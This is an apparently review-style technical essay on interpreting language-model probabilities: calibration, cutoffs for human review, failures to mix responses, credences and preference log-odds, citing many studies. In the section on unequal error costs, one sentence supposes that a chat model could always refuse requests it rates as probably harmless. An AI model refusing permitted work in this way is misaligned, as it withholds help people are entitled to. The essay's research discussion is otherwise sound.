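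Jev has no fitted temperature because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers gave exactly 1.00 to one option, and no temperature can change a probability of 1. TypeSafe says outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should happen 100% of the time. Of the answers at 1.00, 776 of 780 were right in English and 724 of 728 in Portuguese. A displayed 1.00 can mean any probability from 0.995 up, so a few errors are compatible with good calibration, but the user can't tell which answers are wrong.

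Brom also tested using these probabilities to decide which cases need human review. A company might let the model act alone above some cutoff and send all other cases to a person, aiming for 95% or 99% of the automatic decisions to be right. The obvious method is to take a sample of labelled cases and use the lowest cutoff that reaches the target on that sample. Brom allowed cutoffs to miss the target on the full set of cases 5% of the time, and cutoffs chosen this way exceeded that limit in 147 of 190 evaluations. A more cautious method, which requires statistical confidence that the target holds, stayed within the limit in all 190.

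Calibration also held up poorly across languages and kinds of request. With a cutoff chosen on English requests, Jev reached a target of 95% in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same test. After fitting, the multilingual Laya model had an error of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times.

Ordinary language models can also serve as decision models without retraining. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) combines the corrections described earlier. It adjusts for a model's general leaning towards certain labels and positions, then fits a temperature to correct for overconfidence. Fitting the temperature still requires labelled questions. Choices of taste have no right answer, so a tester would first have to decide whose choices to use as labels.

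## Can a model be unsure and still always give the same response?

A model can be unsure and still always give the same response. Suppose the two responses are rival answers to a question, the first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%, and both mistakes are equally bad. The best policy is to give the first answer every time, which is right 60% of the time. Probability matching, which means giving each answer as often as it is likely to be right, is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

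| Probability of the likelier answer | Right if always given | Right under probability matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 50.02% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98.02% |

The best policy is the same in every row, so a model at 0.51 should behave the same way as a model at 0.99. A model that always gives the same answer may therefore have a calibrated belief of only 0.60, so a fixed answer is not evidence of certainty.

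In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state that a rational agent that loses the same amount for every error gives the answer it has the highest credence in, and that this credence is its estimate of its chance of being right. Such an agent can give the same answer a hundred times while estimating a 40% chance that it is wrong.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

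Suppose the probability that a patient has kidney disease is 0.40, and the two responses are to test the patient or not. Failing to test a sick patient costs $r$ times as much as testing a healthy one. The expected cost of not testing is $0.40r$, and that of testing is 0.60. Testing is therefore better once $r$ exceeds 1.5, even though the patient is probably healthy. In general, it is better to act when the probability is above

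$$t = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

| Cost of missing a case, relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

So a fixed choice doesn't even show which possibility the model treats as more likely. If training penalized harmful answers much more heavily than needless refusals, a chat model could always refuse a request that it rates as probably harmless.

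However, a tester can vary the costs to learn something about how strongly a model believes something, even from fixed choices alone. If the model declines the test when $r$ is 1 and recommends it when $r$ is 2, its choices fit a probability between 33.3% and 50%. This works only if the model applies the stated costs correctly.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models do this. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They expressed how serious each error was relative to the other in three equivalent ways, as a probability threshold, as a direct comparison of the two errors, and as a bet. They then used each model's answers to estimate its degree of belief for each case and the degree of belief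 at which it switched choices.

GPT-5.6 Terra switched to acting at probabilities close to the ones the instructions implied. The switching points of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off and depended on the phrasing. Models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt called the action a bet. The stronger models also switched more sharply, almost never acting below their threshold and almost always acting above it. All the answers were sampled at temperature 1, so greedy decoding didn't produce this pattern. In these tasks at least, a strong model can make the same choice nearly every time while its belief is well short of certainty.

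### When it is better to mix

Mixing two responses doesn't reduce expected value if they are equally good, and it can be worth a small loss if many decisions depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose 100 clinics all copy one model's answer, which is right with probability 0.60. They will all be right or all be wrong. If 60 clinics use that answer and 40 use the other one, the expected number of clinics that are right falls from 60 to 52, but at least 40 will be right whatever the truth is. A health service that couldn't cope with 100 simultaneous errors might prefer the split.

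The best-known reason to mix is that somebody else could profit from predicting the choice. Tax authorities audit at random for this reason. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether models mix in such situations, using a game called asymmetric matching pennies. The two players are called Row and Column, and they choose at the same time. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. With a base prize of $10 and the largest bonus for Row, the payoffs are:

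| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

If Row always plays Top to try for the $80 prize, Column can always play Right, and Row gets $10 every time. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, each mixes so that the other is indifferent between their two options. Row plays Top half the time, so Column expects $15 from either side. Column plays Left one time in eight, so Row expects $18.75 from either row. Raising the $80 prize changes how often Column should play Left, but Row should still play Top half the time.

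Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models played both roles with Row's top prize at 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize, and with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. Each version had 12 variants that changed the letters for the two actions and their order. Foster ran each variant 40 times on the open-weight models and 10 times on the commercial ones, starting a new conversation each time.

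With reasoning on, all six models played Top more often as their own prize rose. At the highest prize they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for the people in the 2001 study from which Foster took the game. At the lowest prize, the models' even split between the two actions came mostly from the order in which the options were listed. Gemma 4, for example, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, so it played each action half the time only because Foster had listed each one first equally often.

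The models could work out the equilibrium but still didn't mix. Foster read 68 replies from the versions with the two higher prizes. All 16 by Gemma 4, all 12 by Qwen3.8 and all 20 by Haiku as Column calculated the right mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Always choosing the same action loses nothing against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because both actions have the same expected value. The prompt also described a single game with a stranger. But an opponent who has seen how the same model usually plays could exploit its predictability.

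Foster also offered the models a tool that returned random numbers. Haiku used it in nearly every game and Luna in most, and an opponent who knew their habits could then make no clear profit against either. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of the games with the two higher prizes. Against Gemma and the other three models, such an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

### When the instructions give the probabilities

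In a second task, Foster removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the two letters had unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter, and Luna chose the other one in 6 of 960 replies. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 always chose the more likely letter, with or without reasoning, while reasoning made Qwen3.8 and Nemotron mix the two letters less. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times in 3,840 when it answered immediately, but 46 times when it reasoned first.

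The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probabilities and how often the models chose each letter.

| Model | Without the random-number tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

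A model that always picked the more likely letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would have a gap of 15.4. Even with perfect mixing, chance would produce a gap of about 2.5 for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others. So the tool nearly solves the problem when the model has the right probabilities.

Letting the models see their previous choices had a different effect. When asked to split ten decisions evenly, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences, whereas random choices would do so in about 12. This met the request, but it made the tenth letter predictable from the first nine.

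*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) reports the same pattern and compares it to a step function, because the models consistently picked the option with the slightly higher stated probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30, and it chose A every time. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, although this took little more than repeating the prompt.

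Reading the logits would not have revealed the 0.70 either. The gap between GPT-4o's top two logits ranged from 3.75 to over 16 across the distributions that Jang and colleagues tried, and even a gap of 3.75 gives the top option 0.977 of the two options' combined probability. The log-odds here measure how reliably the model will give its answer. The uncertainty is in the prompt, and the model can state it when asked, but it barely shows in the answer's probabilities.

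The opposite mistake is to treat a fixed choice as a random draw from a belief. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) examined a method that psychologists use to find out what people expect of coins. The model is given a result, such as 3 heads in 10 flips, and predicts the number of heads in 100 flips. The software then simulates ten new flips of a coin with the predicted bias, gives the model the result, and repeats the process many times. If each prediction is a random draw from the model's beliefs, the predictions settle into a pattern that reflects what the model expected before it saw any flips.

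But suppose the model always repeats the share it has just seen, here 30 out of 100. The simulated flips then drift until they reach 0 or 10 heads and stay there. A tester who assumed random draws would conclude that the model believes every coin always lands on the same side. Cui and Yu checked for this by starting from different numbers of heads. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point, even at a temperature of 1, so they came from a fixed rule rather than a belief about coins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same pattern from every starting point. On a second task, about life expectancy, all six models reached the same pattern wherever they started. These models date from 2024, and a tester would have to repeat the check for each new model and task.

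### Three distributions for one coin

Whether 0.60 is the right probability for a response depends on what the probability is meant to describe. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities and illustrates them with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and writers mention heads more often than tails.

| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of "heads" |
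|---|---|---|
| Completion | How text like this usually continues | 0.75, for example |
| Event | How often the coin lands heads | 0.60 |
| Response | What an accurate guesser should answer | 1.00 |

The completion distribution matches the event distribution only if people report events accurately and as often as they happen, which they often don't. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

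The right distribution can also depend on the wording of the prompt. If a text says that a witness saw the coin land and always reports truthfully, the next word should be "heads" 60% of the time. If it says that somebody who knows the bias has to guess, the next word should nearly always be "heads", because that is the best guess. A model that predicts text perfectly would then give "heads" a probability near 1, even though nobody is sure of the outcome.

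Wagner and Abend conclude from this that if a model's confidence in its answer is above 0.5 and the goal is accuracy, it should always give that answer, so the probability of generating it should be higher than the confidence. They therefore think it unsurprising that chat models look overconfident when researchers compare output probabilities with accuracy. They also reject the complaint that a model is unfaithful if it expresses doubt but gives the same answer every time. A model that isn't sure of somebody's date of birth should still give its best guess each time, and it can add "but I'm not sure".

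Wagner and Abend's general warning against reading the probability of generating an answer as confidence is too broad, because that probability is a usable measure of confidence for the calibrated base models in the previous section. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when these models answered trivia questions briefly, their most common answer was right about as often as they gave it. Wagner and Abend's own framework can explain this. Most people who write down the answer to a trivia question know it, much like the witness who saw the coin, so predicting what they will write is close to estimating what is true.

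Wagner and Abend's conclusion also depends on how the software picks tokens. If a calibrated model gives the first answer a probability of 0.60, it will be right 60% of the time under greedy decoding, which is the best it can do. Raising that probability to 1 would improve accuracy only if the software sampled, and it would remove the information about the model's uncertainty. Wagner and Abend distinguish a learned distribution from the function that picks an answer from it, so "should exceed" seems right for how often an answer appears but not for the probability the model calculates.

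Chat models fit the claim better, though not completely. Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families, measuring how much probability would have to move to match a requested distribution. The average was 0.19 or 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. In the OLMo-2 family, it rose at every stage of later training, from 0.236 to 0.442. (There was an exception: the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of a 70-to-30 split, closer than its base version.)

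But Plaut and colleagues found that the probabilities chat models give their answers help separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in the more accurate models. A perfect guesser's probabilities would not help, because it would give its best answer a probability of 1 on every question. Chat models therefore seem to lie somewhere between estimating a distribution and choosing from one.

### Is the 0.60 a credence?

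A calibrated number can be useful even if it isn't a belief. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) point out that researchers who say a model is "70% confident" usually mean it literally, and ask whether such claims are true.

The two main views of what a credence is are mentalism and behaviourism. Mentalists think a credence is a real mental state that, together with what the agent wants, causes behaviour. Behaviourists think it is a number that an observer works out from the agent's choices. If those choices are consistent enough, the observer can describe the agent as if it were maximising expected value with certain credences, even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to them. Keeling and Street think AI researchers have the mentalist view in mind, because the researchers present a model's confidence as an insight into how it works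 and rarely test whether its choices are consistent.

On the mentalist view, they find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict better than chance whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity, which suggests that the model holds information about truth. But a probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and a belief-like state need not come in degrees, as credences do.

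Even if models have credences, sampling settings make them hard for a tester to find. The 0.60 probability changes with the temperature, which the user chooses, but a credence would have to be stored in the model itself and so couldn't change with a user's settings. Other sampling settings cause the same problem. For example, top-p sampling with a limit of 0.5 would remove the second response, because the first response's probability already exceeds the limit.

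Keeling and Street suggest that using a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed is not arbitrary, because training typically uses that temperature and adjusts the resulting probabilities whenever the model predicts the wrong token. This argument is strongest for base models. In a chat model, later training has also adjusted the probabilities to earn rewards, so at temperature 1 they are still the model's own output but not necessarily its estimates of anything.

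The right settings remove a distortion, but they don't give a reason to think the frequencies show the model's credences. Matta and colleagues use "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that a model gives each answer with a frequency that matches its credence that the answer is right. They note that many methods for measuring uncertainty depend on this assumption, usually implicitly. A model that follows the best policy when both mistakes are equally bad would violate it, because it would always give the answer it considers more likely.

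### From a token to a proposition

A credence is about a proposition, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, while the model's probabilities are about tokens. Keeling and Street consider three "bridge principles" that might connect them. Suppose a tester asks the model whether Fincher directed the film, and it gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
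| "Yes" | 0.45 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" | 0.09 |
| "No" and other ways of disagreeing | 0.36 |
| Hedges, such as "probably" or "unsure" | 0.08 |
| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.02 |

The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.45. It fails because it leaves out the probability of "sure", which expresses the same answer.

The additive principle includes all the ways of agreeing, which gives 0.54 for the claim that Fincher directed the film. The same method gives 0.36 for the claim that he did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.90.

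The normalised principle divides 0.54 by 0.90, which gives 0.60. The justification is that only agreement and disagreement express an attitude towards the claim, so the other tokens don't count. That is a good reason to ignore "triangle" but not "probably", which also expresses an attitude. Including hedges would require combining two scales, the probability of the word and the degree of confidence it expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do that.

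Hedges distort the result only a little if they are rare. Here, the result would be 0.55 if all the hedges counted as disagreement and 0.63 if they all counted as agreement. With a prompt that keeps nearly all the probability on the permitted answers, like the one Fei and colleagues used, the difference would be negligible.

Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model can give them different probabilities. Anyone who bases a principle on one wording has to explain why that wording is the right one.

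### Beliefs inferred from many answers

Smolin and Wilder's method doesn't rely on one wording. They treat a belief as a hidden number that influences many answers but doesn't fully determine any of them, and they test whether the number inferred from some answers predicts the others. This is close to the behaviourist view. They cite the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

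For the most capable models, a single hidden number per case predicted the remaining answers well, and allowing two didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, the model's own statement of its confidence provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together, although Keeling and Street had doubted that such statements are a reliable guide. In weaker models they were a much poorer guide.

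These results support describing some models as having beliefs on some tasks, but they don't show that the 0.60 probability on a token is the belief. Smolin and Wilder used probabilities that the models wrote out and decisions sampled from them, not token probabilities. They also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Keeling and Street have since returned to that dispute in *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025), which critically examines arguments meant to debunk claims about AI minds.

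It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the model or to a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case and state a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which reasoning the model had written. So individual runs may be more settled than the variation across all runs suggests.

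Matta and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence obeys the rules of probability, using questions that take two steps to answer. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole answer should never be higher than confidence in the second step when the model is given the answer to the first. They measured a Qwen reasoning model's confidence as the share of 16 runs that gave the same answer, and found that it broke this rule on 31% of questions. Rewording a question also changed the model's confidence by 0.16 on average.

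Some of that may be noise. With 16 runs, a share near 0.60 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the shares for two equal credences would often come out in the wrong order. The runs also used a temperature of 0.5, which Keeling and Street would count as a distortion. The model's beliefs may be incoherent, or its answers may not follow its beliefs, and the test can't fully distinguish these possibilities. In either case, we can't treat the shares as credences without correcting them.

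### A population that disagrees

A split of 60 to 40 doesn't have to involve any uncertainty. If 60% of the people who write about a topic are sure of one answer and 40% are sure of the other, a model that imitates them will give the two answers in those proportions.

Wagner and Abend discuss the question of whether the Earth is flat. Based on a survey of American adults, a model that imitated the population would say the Earth is round 80% of the time, say it is flat 10% of the time, and say it wasn't sure the other 10%. Each reply might sound completely confident. It would be a mistake to read the 80% as the model's credence or as the probability that the Earth is round.

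Even when a population disagrees, its split can be strong evidence for the majority's answer. Suppose 100 people choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and each person independently has a 60% chance of being right. If they split 60 to 40, the probability that the majority is right is about 0.9997. People's mistakes are rarely independent, so the real probability would usually be much lower. As Wagner and Abend note, the wisdom of crowds applies only in some fields.

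Chat models imitate a population poorly when they answer as one person at a time. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer opinion questions as people of various ages, incomes and political parties. It gave the same answer in all 50 runs for 57% of the person-question pairs. When they combined the answers of 100 simulated people, matching real survey results would have required moving 46% of the probability to other answers. The figure was 22% when they instead asked the model to estimate the distribution of answers directly. The population reading therefore suits base models, and the numbers a chat model writes out, better than it suits a chat model's own choices.

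A tester can try to tell imitation from belief by changing the prompt. If the split changes when the prompt names a different group of speakers but offers no new evidence, imitation is the better explanation. A credence should respond to evidence, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were confident when given evidence that fitted the question and less confident when the evidence was irrelevant. But people also write differently after seeing evidence, so a model that imitates them well would respond to evidence too.

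## Do log-odds measure how strongly a model prefers an option?

Some choices, such as which of two investments to make, have no right answer for a model to be unsure about. A probability of 0.60 for one option might then measure how strongly the model prefers it. A standard economic theory links choice probabilities to strength of preference, and sampling from a language model fits it exactly. But the unit of preference strength differs between models and between prompts. Log-odds can be evidence that a model prefers A to B more strongly than it prefers C to D, but they usually can't show which of two models prefers A more strongly.

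### Choices as values plus noise

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value for the person choosing. Each time they choose, random noise raises or lowers each value, and they pick the option with the highest total. Between two options, they pick the higher-valued one slightly more than half the time if the values are close, and nearly always if the values are far apart.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced this kind of model in 1927, with noise that follows a bell curve. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead assumed that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden's conditional logit (1972) became a standard tool in economics. Its noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and its probabilities satisfy Luce's assumption.

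Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token from a language model is a conditional logit. The logit $z_i$ is the value of token $i$, and the temperature $T$ sets the size of the noise:

$$U_i = z_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a separate draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, which falls below $g$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-g})$. Token $i$ wins if, for every other token $j$, $\varepsilon_j$ is less than $\varepsilon_i + (z_i - z_j)/T$. Multiplying the probabilities of these events for a given $\varepsilon_i$, and then averaging over all the values $\varepsilon_i$ could take, gives

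$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\left(-K e^{-\varepsilon}\right)d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}$$

This is the softmax formula with every logit divided by $T$. The log-odds at temperature 1 are the difference between two logits, so they are also the difference between two values. In the running example, the first response's value is 0.405 higher than the second's. The difference between two Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the noise reverses a gap of 0.405 in 40% of runs, but a gap of 4.6 in only 1%. Lowering the temperature shrinks the noise but not the gap. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the model always chooses the response with the higher value, however small the gap. Greedy choices over many pairs can therefore rank the options, but they can't show how far apart the values are.

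Economists who study people see only the choices, so their estimates of the values behind them depend on the noise they assume. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes the two main cases. Gumbel noise gives Luce's probabilities, and bell-curve noise gives the probit model. A preference that wins 99% of the time is 11 times as strong as one that wins 60% of the time under Gumbel noise, but 9 times as strong under bell-curve noise. A tester with an open-weight model avoids this problem because they can read the logits directly and the softmax formula fixes the noise.

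The match between the theory and the software is less informative than it looks, because any set of probabilities above zero fits the formula if we take the logarithm of each probability as that option's value. The formula even fits the choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, which nobody would call a preference. We should call the values preferences only if they stay the same when a tester changes things that shouldn't matter, and the formula doesn't guarantee that.

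### Six tests of twelve models

Buchanan and Foster checked this in June 2026 on seven open-weight models and five commercial ones, all answering with a single token and no reasoning. The options were 170 investment portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The researchers read the logits of the open-weight models. They asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 to 50 times at temperature 1 and counted the answers. They swapped the order of each pair to remove the effect of position, except where they were testing for it.

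They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six tests:

- Completeness: the model gives all its probability to the permitted labels.
- Reflexivity: if both labels describe the same portfolio, the labels get equal probability.
- Monotonicity: a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk gets the higher probability.
- Transitivity: a model that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.
- Continuity: if one portfolio improves gradually from worse to better than another, the model passes through a point of indifference.
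- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others doesn't change the odds between those two.

Every model scored 1.000 for monotonicity and continuity. Continuity is an easy test because the path starts at a portfolio the model ranks below the comparison and ends at one it ranks above. Completeness was at least 0.96 for every model except the two Llama models, which scored 0.90 and 0.76. The table gives the other three scores.

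| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
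| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The models did well on the tests that depend only on which portfolio is ahead and badly on the two that depend on how far ahead it is. On the irrelevant-alternatives test, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a log-odds shift of 0.405, which is the whole lead in the running example. Nine of the twelve models scored lower, so adding an obviously inferior third portfolio shifted their log-odds by more than that on average. The evidence is weaker for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, because chance variation in the counts lowers their scores even if the underlying odds don't change.

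A model's ranking of two options is stable when one has a large lead, but position can decide the choice when the lead is small. In their appendix, Buchanan and Foster report how often the seven open-weight models picked the same slot in both orders, so that position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14% of the pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of the pairs that were equal according to the models' fitted preferences. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's claim that the position bias has no economic consequence because models act on it only when the portfolios are identical.

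### Measuring strength in points of return

To estimate each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that the value of a portfolio is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive $\beta$ means that the model is risk averse. The log-odds between two portfolios are then the difference in $V$ times a scale, $\kappa$, which is the number of log-odds units that one percentage point of value is worth to that model.

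All twelve models were risk averse. Estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a factor of nearly four. The scale varied much more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4.

The table below applies some of these estimates to the two portfolios from the first section. Option A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and Option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

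| Model | Risk aversion $\beta$ | B's advantage, in points of return | Scale $\kappa$ | Log-odds for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 3.2 | 0.039 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 2.2 | 0.098 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 3.7 | 0.249 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 5.6 | 0.632 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 5.1 | 1.482 | 7.6 | 0.9995 |

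All five models would choose B under greedy decoding. Judging by log-odds, Gemma 4 prefers B about 62 times as strongly as Llama 3.1 8B does, but B's advantage in points of return is only 1.6 times as large for Gemma as for Llama. Llama also assigns B a lower probability than Ministral does, even though B is worth more to Llama.

Points of return are the better measure for comparing models. If every logit of a model doubled, its log-odds would double too, but the extra return needed for it to take a given risk would stay the same. The estimate of $\beta$ would also stay the same, because it is a ratio of the effects of risk and return, so the scale cancels.

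This also changes the interpretation of the irrelevant-alternatives scores. Gemma 4 has the worst score (0.122), which corresponds to a log-odds shift of about 2.7, or 1.8 points of return. Llama 3.1 8B has the best (0.920), which corresponds to a shift of about 0.16, or 4.2 points of return. Measured in points of return, the inferior portfolio seems to have affected Llama more.

### Sharper without caring more

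Buchanan and Foster's training experiment shows most directly that the scale is separate from the preference. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk by pushing its log-odds on many pairs towards the values the formula gives for a target $\beta$, then tested the trained model on new pairs.

| Target $\beta$ | Estimated $\beta$ after training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
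| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The training worked well for practical purposes, but Buchanan and Foster are wrong to say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The estimates miss the targets by about four standard errors. The trained models also had much better reflexivity scores, 0.994 and 0.987, but the training directly penalised unequal treatment of identical portfolios. The improvement shows that a developer can train this inconsistency away, not that it disappears once a model has a clear preference.

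For the lower target, three otherwise identical models trained with target scales of 1, 2 and 4 had measured scales of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. The models learned the same trade-off between risk and return, but the log-odds of the third should be about four times those of the first. If the first chose a portfolio with probability 0.60, the third would choose it with probability of about 0.84. The third model's choices are less random, but it doesn't prefer the portfolio more strongly in any sense that matters to an investor.

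Reasoning can have a similar effect. When Buchanan and Foster asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning before choosing, its scale rose from 0.039 to 0.182, while its estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050. The scale also rose in the other three models they tested this way, but estimated risk aversion rose in two and fell in one.

The scale also depends on which pairs the tester chooses. The main estimates used pairs selected for statistical precision. With randomly selected pairs, the scale of every open-weight model was 7% to 47% higher, while $\beta$ changed by at most 12%, possibly because logits don't keep growing in proportion to very large differences between portfolios. A log-odds of 2 may therefore represent different strengths of preference on different sets of questions, even for the same model.

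Fei and colleagues include this difference in their statistical model of multiple-choice answers. They give each of the 189 language models a sharpness parameter, $s$, that multiplies the values of all the options. A value of $s$ above 1 concentrates the probabilities and a value below 1 spreads them out, without changing the order of the options. Setting $s$ to 2 is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which, with two options, raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.69. Fei and colleagues interpret sharpness as calibration rather than knowledge, and the same reasoning applies to preferences.

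Their results don't show how much sharpness varies. Leaving the parameter out lowered the share of answers predicted correctly only from 70.7% to 70.4%. But language models could still differ a lot in sharpness, because the statistical model also estimates each one's ability, and that estimate can absorb some of the difference.

Converting log-odds into points of return solves the problem of scale, but the estimates can still depend on how the prompt is written. Buchanan and Foster repeated the portfolio task with two other prompts. Gemma 4's $\beta$ stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral's was 0.0114 with the original prompt and 0.0043 with both of the others. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a few words replaced by neutral synonyms, and 0.00015 with the portfolios in a compact list. So Llama was one of the most cautious models in the study with the original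 prompt, but almost indifferent to risk with the compact list. It seems reasonable to describe Gemma 4 as having a risk preference on this task, but Llama's estimate reflects both the model and the prompt.

### What a 50-50 split can mean

A model that always picks the first slot will split 50-50 when the tester asks in both orders, as happened with Gemma 4 in the matching game. If the split is also even within each order, position bias isn't the cause, and the model looks indifferent.

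But an even split within each order is still ambiguous. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) discuss this problem using choices about what a runaway trolley should spare. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no real reason to prefer either, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers has very strong reasons on both sides. If the person must choose, a standard random utility model treats both cases as two nearly equal values plus noise.

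Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say that they are undecided, and in their simulations this greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn what someone wants. With a language model, the extra answer could change the odds between the other two, as the third portfolio did. A tester could also improve one option slightly. Someone who was indifferent should now pick the improved option, while someone who was torn may remain torn. For example, if one option saves 1,000 strangers, raising the number to 1,001 is unlikely to make the choice easier. With a model, the tester could check whether the improvement moves the log-odds as much as it does in easy comparisons. Even then, a small shift might mean only that the model ignored the added detail.

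### How preference studies get their choices

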